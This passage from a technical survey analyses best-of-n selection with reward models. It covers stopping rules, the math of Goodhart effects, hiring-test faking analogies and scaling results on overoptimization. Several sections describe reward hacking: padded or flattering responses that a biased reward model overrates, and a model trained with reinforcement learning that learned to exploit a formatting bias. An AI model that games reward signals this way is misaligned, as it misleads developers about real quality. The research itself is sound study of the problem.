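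Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. To reach acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than a fixed n, with the largest savings at the highest rates. At equal budgets, the responses it selected outscored those from best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. Because V and c can be hard to estimate, they also offer a version that stops at a chosen acceptance rate, which avoids setting a cost but still requires someone to decide how good a response must be.

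These savings are measured in reward rather than true quality. A gain of one standard deviation in score is worth only ρ standard deviations of quality, so a developer who sets c relative to the value of quality should divide it by ρ before applying the rule to standardised scores. If ρ is 0.5, this doubles c and sampling stops sooner.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly accounts for how much a prompt's scores vary. The method draws three responses, estimates the mean and standard deviation σ of their scores, and updates both after each further response. It stops when an index of the expected improvement falls to c/σ or below, so the threshold is half as high for a prompt whose scores vary twice as much. The method used about 50% to 88% fewer responses than a fixed 32, but part of that saving lowered quality. With Qwen2.5-7B and one of the reward models, accuracy on maths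 problems fell from 55.2% to 54.0% as the average number of responses fell from 32 to 6.5. A smaller fixed n would also have saved samples, so the comparison with 32 overstates the method's advantage. The method also assumes an accurate reward model, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. If a prompt's scores vary mainly because of noise, the method will draw extra responses for little benefit.

Drawing responses one at a time also makes users wait. The rule in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, by Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, uses at most two batches. After the first, it estimates u, the probability that a new response would score below the best one so far. The expected improvement in that probability from N more responses is

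N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With u = 0.95, another 20 responses would add 1.9 percentage points on average, but with u = 0.99 they would add only 0.09. The rule subtracts the cost of the responses and of the predicted wait from the expected gain, then draws the second batch with the largest surplus, or none if there is no surplus. The predicted wait is based on how long the first batch took, so a slow first batch makes a second less likely.

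In simulations that matched the average score rank of best-of-40, the rule used 10.1% fewer samples when waiting carried no penalty. Knowing each prompt's score distribution exactly would have raised this saving to 25%, so estimating the distribution from one batch loses more than half of the possible saving. When waiting was heavily penalized and larger batches took proportionally longer, the rule reduced the combined penalty for samples and time by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the first batch's speed. The reduction was almost zero when batch size had no effect on the wait, and 2.6% in the intermediate case, which Jacobson and colleagues expect to be closest to a typical server. The waiting times came from an assumed distribution, so these figures may differ on a real server.

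The scale used to value answers also matters. By rank, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th is worth no more than moving from the 50th to the 51st, but with normally distributed scores the first step is about 11 times as large in standard deviations. Valuing answers by rank therefore gives less weight to late improvements. If n is fixed in advance, the best n then grows only with the square root of value over cost, so halving the value of each rank would reduce n by about 30%, compared with nearly half when value is measured in standard deviations. Ranks suit a product where users only prefer one answer to another, but they understate the value of the occasional outstanding answer.

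Adaptive rules can also fail because the scores carry too little information. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) studied a rule that sets n for each question from a predicted probability of success. The raw scores came from a reward model that rates the steps of a solution. Nearly all of them fell in a narrow range and gave no useful signal for dividing samples among questions. After calibration, the same scores allowed a smooth trade-off between accuracy and compute. Recalibration can therefore help an adaptive rule even where it doesn't help best-of-n with a fixed n.

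## Checking for conditions that make more selection harmful

The estimate ρσM_n rises with every extra response, and when sampling takes little compute, it can justify an n in the thousands. Whether those gains are real depends on how the reward model's errors behave among the responses it scores highest.

If the reward model's errors undermine selection, the average quality of the selected response may level off as n grows, or it may peak and then fall while staying above that of a random response. In the worst case, it falls below that of a random response. Errors unrelated to quality can cause a fall from a peak, but only errors related to quality can push the average below that of a random response.

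### Why unrelated errors never make best-of-n worse than a random draw

Suppose each response's score is its true quality Q plus an error that is independent of Q.

1. Take one response and raise its quality, leaving its error and the other responses alone. Its score goes up, so a win cannot become a loss. The probability w(q) that a response of quality q wins therefore never falls as q rises.
2. Exactly one of the n responses wins, so w(Q) averages 1/n. The winner's average quality is n times the average of Q·w(Q).
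3. Subtracting the average quality of all responses leaves the gain, which equals n times the covariance of Q and w(Q).
4. For two independent draws Q and Q′, the product (Q − Q′)(w(Q) − w(Q′)) is never negative, because the better response has at least as high a chance of winning. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the gain is never negative either.

The proof assumes nothing about the size or shape of the errors, but it fails when they are related to quality, because a better response may then be less likely to win. For example, if scores vary more for poor responses than for good ones, as they sometimes do for wrong answers, the winner at a large n may be a poor response that scored high by chance.

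The proof compares best-of-n only with a single random draw, so best-of-1,000 could still be worse than best-of-100. This can happen if the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model with a validity of 0.5 might have a rare fault that adds a huge random amount to the score of one response in 1,000, regardless of quality. If the fault affects no response in the pool, the gain is 0.5·M_n standard deviations. If it affects at least one, the winner is effectively a random response and the gain is zero. The average gain is therefore 0.5 · M_n · 0.999^n. It peaks at 1.14 near n = 135, falls to 0.60 at n = 1,000, and is about 0.01 at n = 5,000.

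Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for lognormal distributions and power laws. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error is independent of quality.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
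- Average quality is finite.
- Very high quality is much rarer than an equally large error. Formally, for some p > 1, t^p times the probability that quality exceeds t, divided by the probability that the error exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, as a threshold t rises, the average quality of responses that score above t approaches the average quality of all responses, so the gain from selection approaches zero.

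The theorem is about all responses that score above a threshold, but it also applies to best-of-n, where the runner-up's score is the threshold. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the responses that score higher. The threshold rises as n grows.

The gain fades because good responses become barely more likely than others to reach a very high score. Suppose the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³. A response with two extra points of quality is then only 6% more likely to score above 100. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 10, the same two points would make it about seven times as likely. Kwa and colleagues also proved that average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises if quality has no upper limit, the errors are independent of quality, and the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does.

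Nobody can observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined its scores. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in quality and error would rarely cancel out. They generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, a smaller reward model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

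This is reassuring for moderate n, but a sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss a fault that affects one response in 100,000. The texts also started from different random tokens, whereas best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt. A developer would need to repeat the test with their own reward model and prompts.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling overrates, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama would write that string with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would never encounter it. A model trained to produce it 1% of the time would have an average score only 0.02 higher. Its KL divergence from the original would be about 13 nats, as much as best-of-n with n = 1.7 million. Reranking therefore has some protection from a reward model's worst errors,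 which do no damage if the language model never writes the responses that trigger them.

Even when the noise has light tails, average quality may not grow without limit if the amount of noise depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, and all others get exact scores. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, but at a very high threshold, ordinary responses with lucky scores far outnumber excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the noisy responses are the most likely to reach a high threshold, but either limit means that quality does not keep growing indefinitely.

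Their results make the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed hard to explain, because quality should not fall when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were related to quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### When quality bends downward as the score rises

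Errors can be related to quality without any rare faults. Higher scores may go with better responses up to a point and with worse ones beyond it. Suppose scores are standard normal, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and responses with score s have an average quality of

0.5s − 0.1(s² − 1)

The validity is 0.5, the same as it would be without the second term. Average quality peaks at s = 2.5 and then falls. Replacing s with M_n and s² with the average square of the top score, which is M_n² plus the variance of the top score, gives the gain from best-of-n.

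| n | Gain predicted from validity | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 2.14 | 0.40 |

Quality peaks just above n = 100 and then falls slowly, but best-of-n stays better than a random draw until n reaches about five million. Most of the loss comes before the peak, where quality rises less than predicted. At n = 64, the gain is only 60% of that predicted from the reward model's validity.

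The curvature would be easy to overlook in validation data, because the linear part of the relationship explains 25% of the variance in quality and the curvature explains only another 2%.

Researchers who study hiring have looked for such bends because employers routinely hire from the top of a ranked list down. They have found little sign of one for ability tests. Coward and Sackett (1990) reported that performance rises in a nearly straight line with ability, but studies of that kind were not very sensitive to bends at the top of the range. Arneson and colleagues (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, therefore tested whether ability stops mattering above some level, and found that more ability continued to go with better performance up to the top.

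Personality traits seem to behave differently. Very conscientious employees, for example, may waste time on small details. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2011) compared the conscientiousness of 602 employees of a large public organisation with their supervisors' ratings of how well they did their core tasks. In simple jobs, such as typist or driver, ratings peaked at only 0.23 standard deviations above average conscientiousness. In complex jobs, such as accountant or engineer, they peaked at 2.33.

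These curves imply very different limits on selection. If conscientiousness is normally distributed, the most conscientious of 16 applicants for a simple job would be rated about 0.2 standard deviations below a random applicant. For a complex job, the most conscientious of 16 would be rated about 0.3 standard deviations above a random applicant, and the rating would be highest when choosing from around 70 applicants.

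The evidence for these curves is mixed. A parabola always peaks somewhere, and few of the 602 employees can have been far out in the tail. Le and colleagues report that the correlation between trait and performance turned negative beyond the peak, which makes it less likely that the bend arose because supervisors gave too many top marks. But a second study, of 956 employees in 25 organisations, found no bend for conscientiousness. It did find one for emotional stability and helpful behaviour towards colleagues, again with an earlier peak in simpler jobs. The bends in the first study explained only one to two percentage points of extra variance, about as much as the bend in the numerical example.

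The contrast between abilities and traits suggests that more selection is more likely to be harmful when a reward model's score mostly reflects how detailed, polite or cautious a response is. Such a score resembles a measure of conscientiousness, because a response can have too much of each quality. Scoring mostly on whether a proof is valid is more like giving an ability test.

### Responses that game the score

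Job applicants can raise their scores on a personality test by exaggerating. The ranking would not change if everyone exaggerated equally, but if a few applicants exaggerate a lot, they end up at the top.

*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared 197 applicants with 73 current employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. Both groups took a personality test with extra questions to detect deliberate distortion. The employees knew their managers would not see the individual answers. On average, the applicants' distortion scores were 1.09 standard deviations higher than the employees'. Rosse and colleagues called a score extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the employees' mean.

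They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness and simulated hiring from the top. They also tried subtracting each applicant's distortion score from the conscientiousness score before ranking.

| Share hired | People hired | With extreme distortion scores | With extreme scores after the adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 162 | 21 (13%) | 21 (13%) |
| 50% | 81 | 19 (23%) | 17 (21%) |
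| 20% | 32 | 14 (44%) | 8 (25%) |
| 10% | 16 | 9 (56%) | 8 (50%) |
| 5% | 8 | 7 (88%) | 4 (50%) |

The trend is striking, although the last row is based on eight people. Rosse and colleagues did not measure job performance, so we can't tell from the table whether the people at the top would have been bad hires. Some may have been as conscientious as they claimed. Even among current employees, who had little reason to exaggerate, distortion scores correlated 0.41 with dutifulness.

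In a 2003 experiment, Mueller-Hanson and colleagues gave some participants an incentive to score well on a test of achievement motivation, then had everyone perform a task. The test predicted performance less accurately in the incentive group. When a smaller fraction of participants was selected, a larger share of them came from that group.

Other researchers doubt that faking matters much in practice. Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, followed 5,266 rejected applicants who reapplied for the same job six months later and retook the test. They had a strong reason to exaggerate more the second time, yet no more than 5.2% improved on any scale. This is good evidence that applicants rarely change their answers after a rejection, but weaker evidence that they were candid, because people who exaggerated equally both times would produce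 the same result.

Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, review the argument that faking can be useful, since someone who knows how to make a good impression on a test may also do so at work. They reject it, partly because a test that rewards faking no longer measures the trait it claims to measure, even if it predicts performance. This objection matters less for best-of-n, where a developer needs only the prediction. If users really do prefer confident, well-formatted answers, a reward model should favour them. The problem begins when a feature continues to raise the score after it has stopped helping the reader.

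Even a small share of low-quality responses with inflated scores can make more selection harmful. Suppose a reward model favours length, and 99% of responses are ordinary, with scores that have a validity of 0.5. The other 1% are heavily padded. Padding raises their scores by two standard deviations on average, but whatever their score, their quality is one standard deviation below that of the average ordinary response. They lower the overall validity only from 0.50 to 0.47, a drop that a developer is unlikely to notice.

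| n | Share of winners that are padded | Average quality predicted from validity | Actual average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 21% | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Best-of-4 works as expected. By n = 64, about a third of the expected gain is lost, and by n = 1,000 the selected responses are on average slightly worse than random ones, although the ordinary responses among them are excellent. The same would happen with any other feature the reward model overvalues, such as flattery or a tone of false certainty.

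Applicants exaggerate because they want the job, but a language model that has never been trained against the reward model has no such incentive, so selecting among its responses doesn't make it pad them more often. The faking studies are therefore more useful for understanding what form the problem takes than for estimating how large it is, and the share of padded responses has to be measured in the model's own output.

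Subtracting a length penalty from the reward is analogous to Rosse and colleagues' adjustment, and their results suggest caution about relying on it. Their adjustment removed three of the seven extreme scorers from the top eight but only one of nine from the top 16. A length penalty also penalises responses that need to be long, just as the adjustment penalised applicants who were truly conscientious.

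### When a correlation fails under optimization

The padded responses are an example of reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it. The definition uses a base policy, which for a language model is the original model before any optimization. A score is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy lowers true reward below the base policy's level.

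The first condition excludes scores that were never any good. If a developer accidentally reversed the sign of the reward and so selected the worst responses, quality would fall, but few people would call that hacking. Under the second condition, a fall in quality from its peak is overoptimization, but it counts as reward hacking only once quality drops below the original model's.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under normal driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But an algorithm that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal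 the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Reinforcement learning on the proxy, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best penalty, the true reward rose to 16.94. Best-of-n returns only responses that the original model wrote, so it cannot move as far from that model as unrestricted reinforcement learning can, and a drop this large is less likely.

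Their definition pools behaviour across all situations, which for a language model means all prompts. For best-of-n, the relevant version uses the correlation among responses to the same prompt.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain from optimizing a correlated proxy, which makes it possible to say how large n can be before harm becomes possible at all. The bound depends on the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved that penalises large shifts more heavily than KL divergence does. As in the derivation of the KL formula, best-of-n makes a response at rank u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The average square of this factor is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For normal scores the bound becomes

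gain/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [M_n − √(1 − ρ²) · (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)]

As long as the right-hand side is positive, best-of-n beats a random draw however the errors are related to quality.

| Validity ρ | Largest n with a guaranteed gain |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 57 |

Below a validity of about 0.21, even best-of-2 has no guarantee. These limits are very conservative because they assume the most damaging pattern of errors that the correlation permits. In the padding example, the guarantee ends at n = 4, but harm begins only near n = 1,000. Still, someone who plans to use best-of-4 with a validity of 0.5 can skip the checks for reward hacking, but the correlation alone is not enough to justify best-of-64.

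### Looking at the top of the range

To find a bend in the relationship between quality and score, or a cluster of responses that exploit the reward model's errors, a developer has to look at the responses that a large n would select. The most direct check is to plot quality against score in the top few percent. With 1,000 scored responses to each prompt, raters who don't know the ranks could judge the responses ranked 1st, 3rd, 10th, 30th and 100th. Averaging each rank over prompts gives five points on the curve. If the simple theory holds, they lie on the same straight line as the rest of the pool.

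The slope of that line is a better guide than the correlation among top scorers, which range restriction lowers.

Showing that quality has stopped rising as predicted takes far fewer prompts than showing that it has started to fall. Suppose raters compare the best of 16 responses with the best of 1,000 for each of 200 prompts, and the validity is 0.5. If the straight line holds, the difference in quality should be 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.09. In the curved example the difference would be only 0.02, so the test would clearly reject the straight line. But detecting that example's decline of 0.05 standard deviations from n = 100 to n = 1,000 would take around 2,400 prompts. It is therefore sensible to stop raising n where the measured gains level off, without waiting for proof that quality is falling.

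If the raters skim and share the reward model's bias toward long, confident answers, the plot will look fine no matter how bad the selected answers are.

Reading the winners can reveal a problem with far fewer labels. A developer can compare 50 winners at n = 1,000 with the winners at n = 16 for the same prompts and look for features that have become more common. In the padding example, about 32 of the 50 winners at n = 1,000 would be padded, compared with four or five at n = 16. Once a reader has spotted such a feature, a script can often count it at every n. A script can measure length without a reader's help, and a steady rise in the winners' average length as n grows is a good reason to have people rate the longest ones.

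Heavy tails can show up in the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses scores about 0.3 standard deviations above the runner-up on average. If the winner often leads by several standard deviations, the developer should read those winning responses first, since a response that far ahead is more likely to have triggered a fault in the reward model than to be that much better.

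## Testing the estimate against measured reward curves

Checking the estimate ρσM_n at large n takes many human ratings. To measure the gain from best-of-64 to within about 0.03 standard deviations, people would have to rate the winner and a random response for roughly 2,000 prompts. For each additional value of n, they would have to rate another 2,000 winners. Most researchers who study overoptimization therefore use a large reward model instead of human raters.

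### How the experiments work

Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022:

1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as true quality. Their *gold reward model* had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project.
2. Generate pairs of responses and let the gold model pick the better one in each. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.
3. Train smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on the comparisons. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
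4. Draw many responses to each prompt, select by proxy score, and record the winner's gold score.

Gold scores take so little compute that an experimenter can calculate the average gold score for every n up to the size of the pool. Gao and colleagues drew their responses from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the scores so that the average response scored zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

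### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Average gold score first rose with n and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. At small d the gain rises along a nearly straight line with slope α. The β term bends the line down. (For reinforcement learning they fitted a different formula, d(α − β log d).)

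Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. A successful advance prediction is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data. But using sixty times as many samples increased the maximum d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test was less demanding than the values of n suggest.

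Both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxies grew. The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model's responses may have varied less in quality, which would shrink α and β by the same factor and leave the position of the peak unchanged.

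Gao and colleagues interpret α and β as signs of two different problems. The proxy's own score also rises roughly linearly with d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to the effect of noise, which is the optimizer's curse. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data.

### Converting α into validity

For n between 2 and 1,000, M_n is 1.28 to 1.33 times d. The estimate ρσM_n is therefore close to a straight line in d, and the simple hiring theory predicts

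α ≈ 1.3ρσ, β = 0

Dividing a published α by 1.3σ converts it into a validity, but σ has to be the spread of gold scores among responses to the same prompt. If the gold scores are scaled to a variance of 1 across all prompts, σ is below 1 because some of the variance is between prompts. In Landesberg's 5,000-prompt study, 81% of the variance in reference ratings was between prompts. With that split, σ would be 0.44, and even a perfect reward model would have an α of only 0.57. Taking σ to be 1 would then give a validity of 0.44 instead of 1.

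When β is positive, the gain peaks at

d = α/2β, or n ≈ exp(d² + 1)

The maximum gold score is α²/4β, which occurs at d = α/2β. One caption in Gao and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score. At the peak, the β term cancels half of αd, so the gain is half what the straight line predicts. The gain returns to zero at twice this value of d.

| α/β | Turning point (n) | n that gives 75% of the peak gain |
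| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | 150 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 12 |
| 6 | 22,000 | 25 |

The last column gives the value of n at which d is half its value at the peak. If the formula holds, any n between that value and the peak achieves at least three quarters of the attainable gain, which helps when the location of the peak is uncertain.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2025, locates the turning point without assuming a particular curve. Let Q be the winner's quality and u its reward rank among all possible responses, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The paper shows that average quality stops changing with n where the average of Q · (1/n + log u) over the winners is zero. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, Q and log u are uncorrelated among the winners at that point. Raising n still helps while the correlation is positive.

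### Where the formula might come from

In a post about their paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that they suspected deeper theoretical reasons for the formula. One candidate is a relationship between quality and score that bends downward, like the example in which responses with score s have an average quality of 0.5s − 0.1(s² − 1). For a general curve bs − c(s² − 1), the gain from best-of-n is

b·M_n − c·(M_n² + v_n − 1)

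where v_n is the variance of the top score. Replacing M_n with 1.3d turns this into 1.3b·d − 1.7c·d², plus a remainder that never exceeds c. That is Gao and colleagues' formula with α = 1.3b and β = 1.7c, and b is the familiar ρσ.

The formula matches the example closely enough to be useful. The gains at n = 4 and n = 64 are 0.46 and 0.70. Dividing each gain by its d gives two points on the line α − βd, so α = 0.73 and β = 0.19. With these values, the formula puts the turning point near n = 120, while the actual one is just above n = 100. It predicts a gain of 0.43 at n = 60,000, where the actual gain is 0.40. The implied validity is 0.56 instead of the true 0.5 because the fit absorbs the remainder into α.

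A developer could therefore try to predict the turning point from measurements at small n, but those measurements would have to be very accurate. If the measured gain at n = 64 were 0.67 or 0.73 instead of 0.70, the predicted turning point would be about n = 70 or n = 220, respectively. Measuring the gain on 2,000 rated prompts would leave an error of about 0.03.

More data would not help if the formula were wrong. In the earlier example where 1% of responses are padded and the reward model overrates them, the gains are 0.47 at n = 4 and 0.72 at n = 64, almost the same as in the curved example. The formula fitted to those two gains predicts a gain of 0.69 at n = 1,000, but the actual gain is −0.04. No smooth curve fitted at small n can predict when a small group of overrated responses will start to make up most of the winners.

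### Checking the straight-line part

The simple theory also makes a prediction that does not depend on the units of either score. If a second reward model measures the gain, it should find a constant fraction of the gain that the selecting model finds, whatever n is. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study of reward-model ensembles, contains the numbers for a test. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) selected summaries of Reddit posts with one reward model and scored the winners with others that had gone through separate pretraining. These are the gains over a single draw for the largest of three model sizes:

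| n | Gain on the selecting model's score | Gain on the other models' scores | Other models' gain if proportional to M_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 2.02 |

The other models' gain is 76% of the selecting model's at every n in the table, as the theory predicts. For the smallest size, the fraction falls slightly, from 83% at n = 2 to 80% at n = 64.

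Both gains still grow more slowly than M_n, and by n = 64 the other models' gain is 17% below the last column. The selecting model's best scores were lower than a normal distribution would produce, so its scores must have a short upper tail. Weaker agreement between the models on the top-scoring samples is not the cause, since the fraction held steady.

Short upper tails seem to be common. Gao and colleagues report that their proxies' scores rose slightly more slowly than a straight line in d. Gold scores can also have short upper tails. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports gold-score skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 for the four prompts it examined in detail. Zero skewness means the distribution is symmetrical, and negative skewness means it has a longer tail on the low side.

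Fitting Gao and colleagues' formula to the other models' gains in the table gives a clearly positive β and a turning point around n = 10 billion, although the data show no sign that selection was becoming less reliable. A short tail can produce a positive β by flattening the curve, but it cannot make quality fall. A positive β is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization when the data stop well before the peak. The proxies' short tails also make heavy-tailed errors an unlikely cause of the falls that Gao and colleagues observed, since such errors would have made the top proxy scores rise faster than a straight line.

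A more recent experiment allows a rough check on the size of the slope. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. They drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and expressed every score in standard deviations, measured over a common set of responses. In these units, under the simple theory, the gain in gold score divided by the gain in proxy score should equal the correlation between the two scores, provided that the correlation and the relative spread of the scores are the same within prompts as overall.

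Two of the proxies correlated 0.71 with the gold score. When Wang and colleagues used them to select among responses from two language models, at a KL divergence of 4 nats (n of about 150), the ratios were 0.76, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.66. The average, 0.69, is encouragingly close to 0.71, but some of the agreement may be luck because the 0.71 was not a within-prompt correlation. Pairwise accuracy would have been a worse guide. Both proxies ordered 79.8% of test pairs correctly, which converts to a correlation of 0.81. An overestimate is expected because the pairs included responses from three language models of different quality and excluded near-ties.

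Wang and colleagues found no turning point up to n = 256. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies moved the models much further from the originals, to KL divergences of 112 to 261 nats. By the end of that training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score still mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their penalty on moving away from the original model. One proxy overvalued formatting such as bulleted lists. The language model learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning, but best-of-n selection with the same proxy showed no such effect.

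### How much more training data helps

Better training data for the reward model should raise α and postpone the turning point. Gao and colleagues found higher gold scores and less overoptimization with more data, but the constants changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

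The threshold of 2,000 is probably specific to their models. Wang and colleagues trained a proxy based on Qwen3, a much newer language model, on only 3,000 pairs, and it ordered about 80% of test pairs correctly. At n = 64, the gold score rose 58% as much as the proxy score for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 75% as much with 20,000 pairs and 83% as much with 80,000.

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much gain a given amount of data can support. Their model has a large universe of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The selector knows only the outcomes of M comparisons (a number unrelated to M_n) and may move at most K nats from the original model. Then

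gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways:

1. *By divergence.* A standard inequality for KL divergence implies that, for any positive t, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(Q − μ)) under the original model, where μ is average quality. For normal quality that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2K).
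2. *By data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM at most are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The selector can do no better than find the best of the 2pM, and the argument that limits M_n to √(2 log n) limits this gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes that the square root of the KL divergence limits the gain in true reward. With a perfect reward model, best-of-n gains about 1.3σd, over 90% of the maximum of 1.41σd, so best-of-n itself can account for little of any shortfall in practice.

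Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can nearly reach the limit. With M comparisons, one can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them all. Together, the limit and this construction suggest that the largest n worth using grows between √M and M. The gain grows far more slowly, roughly as √log M.

They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each size of proxy on ten different numbers of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

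A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly linear in log M over this range. When the labels were free of noise, √log M fitted the larger proxies significantly better. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the gold model's ranking, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't establish the exact formula.

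The choice between the two hardly matters to a developer. On the √log M curve, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 4,800 adds only slightly more to the peak gain than raising it from 38,400 to 300,000. Each eightfold increase in data gives a similar improvement, so the next increase soon becomes too expensive.

The theory explains overoptimization less well. Its limit stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), but it doesn't predict that quality will fall. Taken literally, it would also predict no gain in the experiment, because none of the responses to the 128 new prompts had appeared in a comparison. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so p has to represent how well they generalise. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula can't predict the turning point for a particular reward model.

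### Curves from human raters

There is less human evidence on best-of-n at large n, and it is older. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, and used several scores to select the best of up to 2,048 candidates. One score was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and the others were reward models trained on human comparisons. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

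Rates of agreement with human raters suggest why. On summaries from models trained only on examples, ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time, which converts to a correlation of 0.22. On summaries from a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, or no correlation. The reward models still agreed with people on 62% of comparisons between these better summaries, a correlation of 0.37. So a validity estimated on ordinary responses remained useful for the reward models but not for ROUGE. These conversions are rough, partly because the human labels are noisy. Two of the researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

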